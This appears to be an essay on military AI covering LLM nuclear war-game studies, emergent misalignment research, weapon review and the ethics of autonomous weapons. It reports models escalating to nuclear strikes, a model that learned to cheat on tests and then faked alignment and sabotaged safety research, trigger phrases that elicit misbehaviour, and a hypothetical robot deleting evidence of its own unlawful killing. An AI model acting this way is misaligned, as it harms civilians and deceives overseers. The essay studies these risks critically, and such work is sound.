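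In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put five language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in charge of fictional countries and let them choose actions ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five escalated at first, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). They chose peaceful actions more often than aggressive ones, but most occasionally turned to violent or nuclear attacks. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without a chatbot's usual further training, justified a nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it," as quoted in Salon's *Does AI want to nuke us?* (2024).

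Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced, truthfully or not, what it intended to do. Occasionally the program replaced a side's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew it was an accident.

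The tournament had 21 games and 329 turns. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each of three levels of escalation.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or beyond | Threat of strategic nuclear attack or beyond | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but the accident rule twice raised its choice to that level from a slightly lower one, a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in another. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model used any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest choice any model made was to return to the starting position, in 6.9 per cent of cases.

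A deadline changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. It seldom used nuclear weapons in games without one, and lost all four of those matches against the other models. When there was a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six out of eight games. An army that had tested it only without deadlines would have wrongly considered it restrained, a mistake like that of the engineers whose clips contained no aid convoys.

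Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training on human ratings, which may have rewarded peaceful-sounding answers. On this view, the training meant the model needed more pressure to escalate, but didn't rule escalation out. He accepts that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. The deadlines were also part of particular scenarios, so he couldn't fully separate their effect from that of the other details.

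In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected far more data by using 151 written scenarios instead of such long games. They varied the countries and the wording and asked eight models each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Seven of the eight models recommended these options most often when advising North Korea.

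### What the simulations leave out

Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial". A model that gave up territory in his games moved closer to losing, but nobody suffered if it used a nuclear weapon. He also gave the leaders personalities and told the models that one leader was unpredictable, so Gemini may have been following its instructions when it played that leader unpredictably. Human players also take risks in war games that they might not take if real cities were at stake.

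A single answer is weak evidence of a stable motive. Jensen and colleagues ran identical escalation questions five times each and found that all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. They report that *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. An inclination that depends on the language a model reasons in is a poor basis for predicting what the model would do in a war.

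A model's stated reasons don't settle why it acted. When Rivera and colleagues asked one model why it had opened peace negotiations, it recited the opening lines of *Star Wars*. Newer models give much better explanations, and Payne's produced about 780,000 words of strategic reasoning. But a model can still give an articulate explanation for a choice that had some other cause.

Applying results from these games to weapons requires separate evidence. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that a criticism of one type of military AI doesn't always apply to another. Engineers can learn almost nothing about the recognition software in a drone that hunts trucks from a chatbot that threatens nuclear war in a game. The chatbot's behaviour is more relevant to a system that summarises a crisis for a general or ranks his options. Even there, the simulations can reveal a dangerous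 tendency but can't establish that a model is safe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* goes further, stating that no method yet exists to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

### How narrow training can spread

Training can also change behaviour that its designers did not intend to change. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. The examples contained nothing about politics or violence. The researchers then asked the model a selection of open-ended questions unrelated to code. In about 20 per cent of its answers, it said things such as that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice, while the original model did neither.

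They then trained another copy on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a class on computer security. The broader misbehaviour vanished. Since the code was the same, it can't have caused the misbehaviour on its own. One interpretation is that the first set of examples taught the model to act like an assistant that secretly harms people, while the second taught it to act like one that helps a teacher.

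Anthropic reported a related effect in November 2025. Its researchers let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by making a program appear to pass its tests. As it learned to cheat, it also became more likely to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims and sabotage research on AI safety. When the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour didn't appear.

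Work in 2026 has confirmed the effect but cast doubt on how general it is. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that the share of misaligned answers from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B rose from zero to about 41 per cent after training on risky financial advice. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 openly available models, both very large. The models usually learned their task before they began giving misaligned answers, so stopping the training early prevented the problem in most cases and kept over 90 per cent of the task performance.

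*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect was brittle. A few well-behaved examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but much of the apparent cure came from differences in answer length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misbehaviour and recovery. By contrast, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the effect robust across model families and sizes, though it agrees that the cause is contested.

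These results conflict on how common the effect is, but they are all consistent with some large models behaving badly in unrelated situations after long enough training on examples of unexplained harm. Small details of the examples can determine whether this happens. An army that chose the most capable model available might therefore face a higher risk than one that used a small model.

### Training a model to kill for a stated reason

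None of these experiments trained a model on military decisions, so any lesson for weapons is an inference, and it applies only to language models and similar systems with a broad range of behaviour. A recogniser that has learned to spot propane tanks gives no advice and has no other behaviour that the training could damage.

The insecure-code experiment suggests that when a language model is trained to select or approve targets, the reasons in its training data could matter as much as the attacks. A developer might train the model on thousands of strike records. Videos like those that Ukrainian units submit for points show what a crew hit, but not why the crew considered the target lawful. A model trained on attacks without reasons might start to behave harmfully in other tasks too. Including a lawful reason with each attack might prevent this.

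Researchers could test this without building a weapon. They could train three copies of a model on identical simulated attacks, giving the first copy no reasons, the second genuine legal reasons and the third obvious pretexts. They would then question all three about matters unrelated to war and ask them to judge new attacks, some unlawful. If the second copy behaved like the first, the analogy with insecure code would fail.

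Even after a favourable result, a model that has learned that killing is acceptable for a good reason may also have learned that it is acceptable whenever somebody states one. In the Vals AI test, one false claim about the task changed GPT-6 Astra from hardly ever marking targets to nearly always marking them. A commander who wanted to attack a village could supply a false reason just as easily. Training would therefore have to include orders that give a convincing reason to attack but conflict with the evidence, such as one describing an "enemy command post" above a picture of a school, and reward the model for refusing them.

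Anthropic's method of telling a model during training that its bad behaviour is acceptable also has limits. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews several studies of this and other remedies. In one, the method made two of six models more willing to carry out explicit requests for the behaviour it was meant to prevent. In another, three remedies reduced misbehaviour overall, but particular triggers, including some harmless prompts, still produced it. A weapon could therefore pass an ordinary test but misbehave when its orders contained a certain phrase.

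### Checking a weapon before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, already requires its parties to review new weapons. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review and need not publish the result. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules.

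The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires developers of autonomous weapons to verify the hardware and software and test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must approve many such weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. The Congressional Research Service notes that a weapon must be tested again if machine learning changes how it operates.

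A review could also set an alignment threshold, a pass mark for how often a weapon's choices match its designers' intentions. Drinkall's civilian target rate is one candidate measure. An army might reject any weapon that attacks a civilian target in more than one scene in 1,000. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon meets this standard, testers would need about 3,000 independent scenes without a failure. The result would hold only for scenes like those tested, and a drone that follows columns could pass all 3,000 if none contained an aid convoy. Testers therefore need to include scenes in which the intended goal and its likely substitutes would lead to different choices.

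Adversarial testers, who try to make the weapon fail, can find such scenes faster than random sampling can. But a threshold based on their results doesn't limit the weapon's failure rate in war, because if they find ten failures in a month, nobody knows how often those ten situations will occur in a war. An army would need both kinds of test. It would also need a rule that certain failures, such as firing on people who are surrendering, require a redesign however rare they are.

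In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the AI Alignment Problem*, Hartridge and Walker-Munro (2025) bring the problem of wrong goals into the legal debate. They see the hard part of making an autonomous weapon as "ensuring that it only kills the right people", rather than making it able to kill. They argue that good goals are hard to specify for autonomous systems, that an intelligent system can pursue a stupid goal, and that apparently simple fixes may not work. They also examine the implications for testing and for states' duty to respect humanitarian and human rights law.

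A conventional review assumes that a weapon will stay fairly stable. A lawyer can examine a bomb's blast radius and expect the next bomb from the same factory to behave the same way. A learning system may change with each update, sometimes greatly. An assessment based on Opus 4.5's 6 per cent on the satellite pictures would have been badly wrong about Opus 5.5 less than a year later. The operator's instructions can also change a system's behaviour without retraining, as when a different description of the task transformed GPT-6 Astra's answers. Reviewers would have to examine the model together with the orders and software around it, and decide which updates count as a new weapon.

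Retesting after every change can be slow and expensive, and an army at war may want updates every week. One compromise is to freeze the weapon's software between reviews and test every new version on a fixed set of revealing scenes, such as the aid convoy and the surrendering soldier. Developers would eventually learn to pass a fixed set, so reviewers would need to keep part of it secret and replace it regularly.

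Militaries can also adopt general-purpose models faster than reviewers can examine them. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that the adoption of language models, which helped to identify and prioritise targets in Iran, has far outpaced the ability to test them. Software that only recommends targets may not count as a weapon, although a general who follows its advice can cause the same deaths. Transformer contrasts language models with Waymo's self-driving cars, which collected data over millions of miles and still drive only in carefully mapped places. Claude and ChatGPT have had no comparable training for the battlefield, which is consistent with the unreliability that Anthropic cited in its dispute with the Pentagon.

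### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed common rules on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. At the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, members agreed that a group of government experts would spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, but the conference did not give them a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

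About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that, in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations.

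The Red Cross wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Inspectors could apply the ban on targeting people by looking at what a weapon is for, but the ban on unpredictable weapons would require agreement on how to measure predictability. Colijn and Podar criticised a 2024 draft from the Geneva talks for relying too much on testing, and proposed regulating the algorithm that sorts people and objects into targets. That would let inspectors examine the training data and check whether it included any aid convoys. But states guard such data closely, because an enemy who knew what a weapon had learned to look for would know how to hide from it.

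## Whether a machine can kill for the right reasons

The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would cover even a weapon that never made a mistake. Some philosophers would defend such a rule by arguing that a machine can't kill for a reason, even when it kills only enemy soldiers. If machines ever have reasons and feelings, their makers might also wrong them by building them to fight.

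### The argument from right reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a machine's lack of reasons into an objection of its own. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who decides whom to kill in war ought to do so for the right reasons.
2. A machine can't act for reasons.
3. So something is wrong when a machine decides whom to kill, even if it kills only lawful targets.

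The just war tradition, a body of thought about when and how states may fight, requires a state to go to war with the right intention. In the first premise, Purves and colleagues extend this requirement to every decision to kill in battle. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) repeats an everyday example they use to show that intentions matter. Giving Mary flowers is generous if the aim is to cheer her up, but spiteful if the aim is to make her boyfriend jealous.

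Purves and colleagues also imagine two soldiers. One is a racist who goes to war to kill people of a race he hates. His country's cause is just and he shoots only lawful targets, but his motive still seems to make his conduct worse. The other is a sociopath. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he never sees harm to them as a reason not to act. He joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders, and he obeys the rules on distinction and proportionality. He fights well because the suffering he causes doesn't move him. They think that anyone who objects to sending this man to war should also object to sending an autonomous weapon.

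The second premise depends on what it takes to act for a reason. On the accounts that Purves and colleagues find most plausible, an agent must either have beliefs and desires or be able to see something as counting for or against an action, and these probably require consciousness. A drone that loses 100 points for each civilian it kills has a motive to spare civilians, in the sense that it regularly avoids killing them. But on these accounts it has no reason to spare them, because it doesn't understand that their lives matter.

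Purves and colleagues also argue that nobody can turn moral judgement into rules for a machine to follow. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) explains this objection. Better software might overcome it, but wouldn't affect the argument from right reasons, which applies even if the machine chooses its targets as well as a person would.

They accept that other considerations could outweigh their objection, for example if machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) starts instead from strong moral reasons to develop such weapons, which any case for a ban would have to outweigh. Both sides could therefore agree that the reasons behind a killing matter and still disagree about how many lives a machine would have to save to outweigh that concern.

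The sociopath is a less reliable guide to machines than he seems. Part of the unease about him is the practical worry that a man who doesn't care about harm may break the rules when nobody is watching. The example assumes that he always obeys, but readers may still worry. It is also unclear whom his indifference wrongs. An enemy soldier he lawfully shoots loses no more than if a conscientious soldier had fired. If the fault lies in the sociopath's character, the machine may not share it, because it has no character to criticise.

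### Soldiers who act from drill or hatred

Two of the philosophers who proposed the argument later conceded, in Skerker, Purves and Jenkins's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, that it "cuts both ways". They point out that a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, the argument would favour replacing them with machines.

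Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, argues that a weapon that can't act for a wrong reason is morally preferable to ordinary troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Only ideal troops would be better than the machine on this measure, and even they might lose their advantage if machines saved more lives.

Whether Young is right depends on how bad it is to kill for no reason. Suppose that soldiers carry out 100 lawful killings, 80 of them for the right reasons, 15 by reflex and 5 out of hatred, while a machine carries out 100 for no reason at all. Let n be the badness of killing for no reason and h the badness of killing out of hatred. If a reflex counts as no reason, the soldiers' total is 15n + 5h and the machine's is 100n, so the machine does better when

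5h > 85n, or h > 17n

If killing for no reason is not a fault, n is zero and the machine always does better. But if it is even a tenth as bad as killing out of hatred, the soldiers do better, by 65n to 100n.

The 15 reflex killings are also open to dispute. Armies drill recruits to fire at suddenly appearing targets without stopping to think. Skerker and colleagues reply that what matters is whether someone is able to act for moral reasons, not whether he does so each time. A soldier who fires from drill can still understand what he has done, talk about it afterwards and regret it. But the racist soldier may also have this ability and refuse to use it. If only the ability matters, there is nothing wrong with his lawful killings, even though his case helped make the first premise persuasive.

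Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges this way of arguing. He observes that nearly every critique of autonomous weapons depends on their not being human, including the claim that a combatant who kills must be able to suffer psychologically. Even if true, that claim would need defending against the objection that a soldier's remorse does not help the person he has shot.

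### Whose reasons count

A commander has reasons even if her weapon has none. Dombrovszki points out that responsibility in an army passes up the chain of command, and he thinks it may be enough for commanders to give their orders with the right intention. He adds that armies want machines without moral feelings because they follow directions precisely, so the resemblance to the sociopath is "not a bug, but a feature". This explains why armies want such machines but doesn't justify them, since an army might want human sociopaths for the same reason.

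A commander who sends a drone to stop trucks carrying shells that will be fired at her platoon has a good reason to stop them. But she doesn't know which driver the drone will attack, and if he is surrendering, her reason doesn't justify killing him. An artillery officer who shells a crossroads doesn't know who will be there either, though, and few people think artillery is wrong for this reason.

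Missiles pose the same difficulty. Skerker and colleagues answer that the person who fires a gun or an ordinary missile chooses the target, even from a submarine far away, and can still think about the weight of what he is doing. But some missiles choose targets themselves. Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), mentions Boeing's SLAM-ER cruise missile, which could pick a target once it reached its area of operations. If the objection covers this missile, armies have been doing something wrong for years without much public protest. Otherwise, critics need to explain how it differs from the weapons they object to.

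An anonymous reviewer argued to Skerker and colleagues that a weapon too simple to follow the rules of war is a tool, so the commander does the killing, while one sophisticated enough to follow them may be a moral agent. Skerker and colleagues accept the point about simple weapons but deny that following the rules well requires moral agency. Soldiers break the rules partly through errors of fact, such as mistaking a camera for a gun, and partly through errors of execution, such as reacting too slowly. A machine could make fewer of both, and so follow the rules better than a soldier does, without understanding why killing matters.

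This reply shows that such a machine is possible, but it doesn't explain why a weapon stops being the commander's tool when it gets better at recognising cameras. By the reply's standard, the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was a tool, because it matched pictures of propane tanks, and its operators did the killing.

Landmines make the argument's drawback clearer. A traditional mine kills whoever steps on it. A mine with sensors and software might spare a child and explode only under a soldier. Purves and colleagues accept that their objection applies only to the second mine, because only that mine chooses whom to kill, but they think its advantages may outweigh the objection. Most people would easily choose the second mine, which suggests that the objection has little weight when lives are at stake.

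Self-driving cars may also have to choose whom to hit in a crash. Purves and colleagues suggest that cars differ from weapons in having a peaceful purpose and rarely making lethal decisions, but they accept that their argument might rule out cars too. Dombrovszki replies that lawful killings of combatants shouldn't count, leaving only accidental deaths to compare. This reply assumes the point in dispute, because the original objection was that a machine does wrong when it kills a lawful target.

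### Respect for the enemy

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that autonomous weapons wrong the soldiers they attack. He draws on Thomas Nagel's essay "War and Massacre" (1972), which argued that even hostile acts should be directed at a person as a person. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow argues that an attacker must acknowledge what makes the target someone he may kill. A machine can't do this, so when it selects a man, nobody has decided that he in particular should die, and Sparrow thinks this treats the enemy like vermin.

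Sparrow himself identifies the argument's main weakness, which is that its strongest form depends on seeing the robot itself as the killer. If the robot is only the means by which a commander kills, whether its use is disrespectful depends largely on convention, just as customs determine what counts as a respectful burial. He thinks convention is still enough to support a ban. But conventions can change, and an army that saved many lives by breaking this one would have a strong defence.

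Jenkins and Purves, in *Robots and Respect* (2016), reply that there is no real distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones, since an unseen bomber doesn't acknowledge its victims' humanity in any obvious way. In his response, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), Sparrow defends the idea that some weapons are evil in themselves. Skerker and colleagues aren't convinced that autonomous weapons belong in this group, because a robot's bullet hurts no more than a soldier's, while poison gas and napalm are cruel to the people they hit.

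A different account of the disrespect is based on an implied contract between soldiers. Shooting at a stranger is normally wrong, but on this account soldiers may do it in war because each side's volunteers give up the right not to be targeted by the other side's soldiers. Both sides benefit, because each can defend its country and the rules limit what either may do. People similarly give up some rights so that police can arrest suspects and protect everyone.

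Skerker and colleagues hold that people can give up such rights only to someone capable of having duties. A client who lets her accountant see her tax records hasn't allowed him to send them to another firm, and an executive can't hand a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. A robot can't have duties, they argue, because it doesn't value its own life and so can't understand what another person's life is worth to him. A soldier wounded by an enemy soldier has no grounds for resentment, but one wounded by a robot may resent the officer who sent it.

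No soldier signed this contract, so the argument depends on what soldiers would accept. They might well agree to face robots if robots were better than humans at recognising surrender, and the terms would be equal if both armies used them. Skerker and colleagues set aside conscripts, who never agreed to serve, and say that they don't expect to convince sceptics. They mainly want to explain why many people find death by robot repellent. One of the three admits that he finds being killed by a robot no worse than being killed by a terrorist.

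Artificial guilt would not satisfy Sparrow or Skerker and colleagues. Arkin's ethical adaptor, which takes away a robot's weapons as its guilt score rises, changes what the robot does after a mistake, but the robot still doesn't recognise its victim as a person. Skerker and colleagues say that a machine and a human would not be performing the same action even if they made the same calculation and launched the same attack. But a soldier trying to survive an encounter with either would care much more about the calculation than about whether the actions differ.

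### The choice not to shoot

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The law of war would have allowed Orwell to shoot the man. Orwell was a poor shot, but he wrote that he held his fire partly because the trousers made him look like a fellow creature rather than a fascist.

Alex Leveringhaus (2022) examines the objection that autonomous weapons replace human agency with artificial agency. In his own version of the argument, human agency is valuable because people can do otherwise. A soldier who is allowed to kill someone can decide not to, out of pity or mercy or because the killing seems pointless. A machine that has identified a lawful target will attack unless its programming includes a reason to stop. An essay from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI also defends the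 value of the human ability to refrain from what the law allows but doesn't require, and connects this choice with human dignity.

Designers could try to build mercy into a machine. If they programmed it to spare one lawful target in twenty at random, it would spare people for no reason, as a faulty gun does. A rule to spare anyone who was half-dressed would only narrow whom it attacked, and the designers would be the ones deciding to show mercy. A language model might recognise pitiable situations that its developers never listed. The question for Leveringhaus would be whether the machine could really have chosen otherwise, and a tendency its developers had trained into it would probably not be enough.

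The man with the trousers would welcome any of these machines. But the freedom to spare someone comes with the freedom to kill someone the law protects. Suppose that, out of 100 lawful targets, soldiers spare 5 out of mercy but also shoot 3 prisoners. They kill 98 people, while a machine that spared nobody and shot no prisoners would kill 100. The soldiers kill two fewer people, but the three prisoners had a right to live that the five spared targets lacked. The comparison depends on figures that nobody has. It also leaves out the value of soldiers being able to refuse a leader who wants to use the army against his own country.

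A similar worry arises about machines that refuse unlawful orders. An article from the University of Southern Denmark argues that a weapon that stops its user from breaking the law doesn't help him comply with it, because it takes away his chance to comply deliberately. This loss matters if armies want soldiers who understand their duties, and it may leave soldiers unprepared to use weapons without such limits. But protecting villagers matters more than preserving a soldier's chance to make the choice himself.

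### Building a being that wants to fight

All these objections assume that the machine has no inner life. They would not apply to a machine that understood the value of life and acted for moral reasons. Enemy soldiers might be able to give up their rights against it, as they do against one another. But it would probably have moral status, meaning that people could wrong the machine itself, and its makers would need to justify creating it for war.

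The philosopher Steve Petersen defends what he calls robot servitude, arguing that it can be permissible to build artificial people who want to do our chores, such as laundry. Such a robot would not be a slave in the ordinary sense, because nobody would have to force it to do anything. It would enjoy the work and live a satisfying life by its own standards. People don't choose their basic desires either, since these come from genes and upbringing. And the robot couldn't complain that its makers should have given it other desires, because with very different ones it would have been a different robot.

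Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who have written about the rights of AI systems, argue that a creature's gratitude for existing doesn't settle what its creators may do to it. Parents can't justify killing their child by saying that they wouldn't have had him otherwise. They think creators owe their creations more than strangers do, because the creators are responsible for what those creations are like. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a conscious probe designed to long to fly into the Sun and die collecting data. The probe is delighted with its mission, but its delight seems to be part of what is wrong with designing it that way.

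"Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom" proposes two rules for AI systems with human-like moral status. The system should have enough self-respect to value its own life properly, and enough freedom to examine its values and perhaps reject them. A drone that longed to dive into the first truck it saw would break both rules. One that valued its life but would give it up to save a platoon might satisfy the first. Few armies would buy a drone that followed the second, because it could decide after deployment that it didn't want to fight.

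In *Against Willing Servitude* (2025), Adam Bales argues that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. This objection would apply even if they were happy. Petersen's point about human desires is the hardest for this view to answer, since evolution and parents shape people without destroying their autonomy. One possible reply is that evolution has no purposes for anyone, and good parents leave a child able to outgrow the purposes they had in mind. A company exercises much more control if it designs a being's deepest wishes for the company's benefit and tests the being to make sure those wishes never change.

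Two identical machines might both want to serve, one because a developer designed it to and the other because of an accident in training. If autonomy depends only on what a mind can do, the machines are equally autonomous. If it also depends on whether someone else has arranged that mind for their own purposes, only the designed machine's autonomy has been violated. People who share Bales's conclusion but don't object to the accidental case need the second view, while Petersen's defenders will prefer the first.

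Petersen's case is harder to defend for machines that fight than for machines that do laundry. Washing clothes harms nobody, but a being that wants to fight can satisfy its wishes only by harming others or being ready to. If combat were its greatest pleasure, a ceasefire would make its life worse, and its owners would have created someone who would benefit from another war. Designers could avoid this by making it care about protecting people, so that peace would satisfy it too. Not giving weapons an inner life at all seems far safer while nobody knows how to tell whether a machine has one.

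### How recruits differ

Armies already shape people's reasons for fighting. They separate young recruits from their families and train them to obey orders and risk their lives for one another. If this is permissible, giving a machine the same motives might seem no worse.

A human recruit comes to training with family, friends and opinions. He can compare what the army tells him with what he already believed, complain to his family, or leave when his service ends. Volunteers also agree to be trained, at least in outline. A newly built machine has agreed to nothing and has no earlier convictions that might lead it to question its purpose. Its makers can also give ten thousand copies of it the same devotion, whereas training works unevenly on people.

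In another way, the recruit may be worse off than the machine. If he learned from childhood that killing is wrong, training has to overcome that belief, and he may later feel that he betrayed himself. Indoctrination is wrong partly because it overrides what someone already thinks. That objection doesn't apply to a machine designed from the start to fight, because it has no earlier beliefs to override or betray.

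Retraining an existing system would be more like training a recruit. A general language model learns from human writing about mercy, law and grief before a contractor adapts it to select targets. If the model had moral status, changing what it cared about might wrong it in ways that building a new system would not. The closest human parallel would be a child soldier, since adults also control children and decide what they may learn. Few people think a child's eagerness to fight excuses the adults who trained him.

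### Robots that can be punished

Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* proposes building machines for which punishment would make sense. A useful military robot must tell friend from foe and combatant from civilian. It will sometimes get this wrong, so it needs a way to notice and correct its errors, which is the purpose guilt serves in people. It must also respond appropriately when people blame it, because blame carries information about what it did wrong.

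What such a robot would have to care about depends on the purpose of punishment. If the aim is only to correct the robot, engineers can retrain it or lock its weapons, as the ethical adaptor does, but calling this punishment adds little. The robot needs to treat blame as evidence of a mistake, but it doesn't need to mind being blamed.

Deterrence requires more, because a threat works only on something that values what it could lose. The designers would have to make the robot value its survival, its access to missions or its standing among its comrades. A robot that feared destruction would be quicker to shoot a man who might attack it. It would also have a reason to hide its mistakes. Suppose the robot loses 50 points if investigators discover an unlawful killing, and that they have a 90 per cent chance of discovering it if the robot keeps the video and a 20 per cent chance if the robot deletes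 it. Deleting the video reduces the robot's expected loss from 45 points to 10. A separate recorder that the robot can't edit would remove that option, though the robot might still choose to attack where no camera had a clear view.

Some people also think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, or that victims' families are owed a sincere apology. A robot could meet these demands only if it could suffer and understand what it had done. Engineers would then be creating a being that can suffer so that people could blame it. It would presumably deserve a fair trial before being punished, with the chance to argue that its designers were at fault.

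That defence would often be a good one. An officer who sent a robot into a crowded market and the company that trained it might both be glad to see the robot tried in their place. Punishing the robot should therefore never reduce anyone else's liability.

### Who answers for a designed motive

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow considers holding the programmers, the commander or the machine responsible for a robot's war crime, and finds a problem with each. The programmers may be unable to predict what a learning system will do. Dombrovszki adds that they usually work in large teams and that their code may have come from an unrelated project, such as a self-driving car. The commander may know even less about the software than the programmers do. The machine isn't the kind of thing that can take responsibility. Sparrow concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons, because waging war justly requires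 that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

Others think he has overstated the problem. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, argues that people's existing moral understanding of war is enough to decide who is to blame for wrongful killings by autonomous weapons. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that responsibility is the crucial question and care more about whether the weapons distribute risk fairly among the people a war endangers.

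The philosopher Michael Robillard argues that the designers are responsible because a weapon merely carries out conditional orders that they wrote in advance. Skerker and colleagues object that if designers took the place of combatants, the enemy could lawfully attack an elderly engineer thirty years after he had worked on an aircraft. But someone can be responsible for a death without becoming a military target, so a court could question the engineer about his work without making it lawful to attack him.

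Designing a weapon's motives can make responsibility easier to trace than Sparrow suggests, because somebody usually chose them. Civilian deaths can have very different causes, and different people can be the ones who should answer for them.

| Why the weapon killed civilians | Who should answer |
|---|---|
| Its software valued one soldier's life at four civilian lives | The officials who set or approved that value |
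| It learned to attack any column of vehicles, and nobody had tested it on aid convoys | The engineers who designed the tests and the officials who accepted them |
| Its commander used it in a city after reviewers had approved it only for open country | The commander |
| A minister ordered engineers to remove its limits on firing at protesters | The minister, and any engineers who knew what the change was for |

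None of these people needs to have foreseen the particular victim. An official who approves a weight of four has accepted that saving soldiers will sometimes kill a larger number of civilians, even if he never learns the civilians' names. The engineers could fairly say that he gave the order, unless they had hidden the number in a technical appendix and told him that the weapon "protected civilians".

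Zárdai (2023) points out in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War* that systems defined by their objectives can learn behaviour that even their designers find hard to predict. If everyone took reasonable care and the weapon still killed a family for a reason nobody could have anticipated, it may be unfair to blame anyone. The state can still owe the survivors compensation, as a company that stores explosives may have to pay for an accident that wasn't its fault. Sparrow could reply that someone should answer for the deaths, and that money can't replace this. His reply is strongest when officials knew they couldn't predict the weapon's behaviour, but then they can answer for deciding to use it.

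An army can make responsibility harder to avoid by recording each choice about a weapon's motives as it is made. A developer might train a language model's general values, a contractor might adapt it for targeting, and a commander might write its orders for the day. Unless each of them signs for their own part, they may blame one another, and investigators may be unable to tell who was responsible. The record should include the alternatives they rejected, such as a lower weight on soldiers' lives or another month of tests, because these show what each of them knew when they chose.
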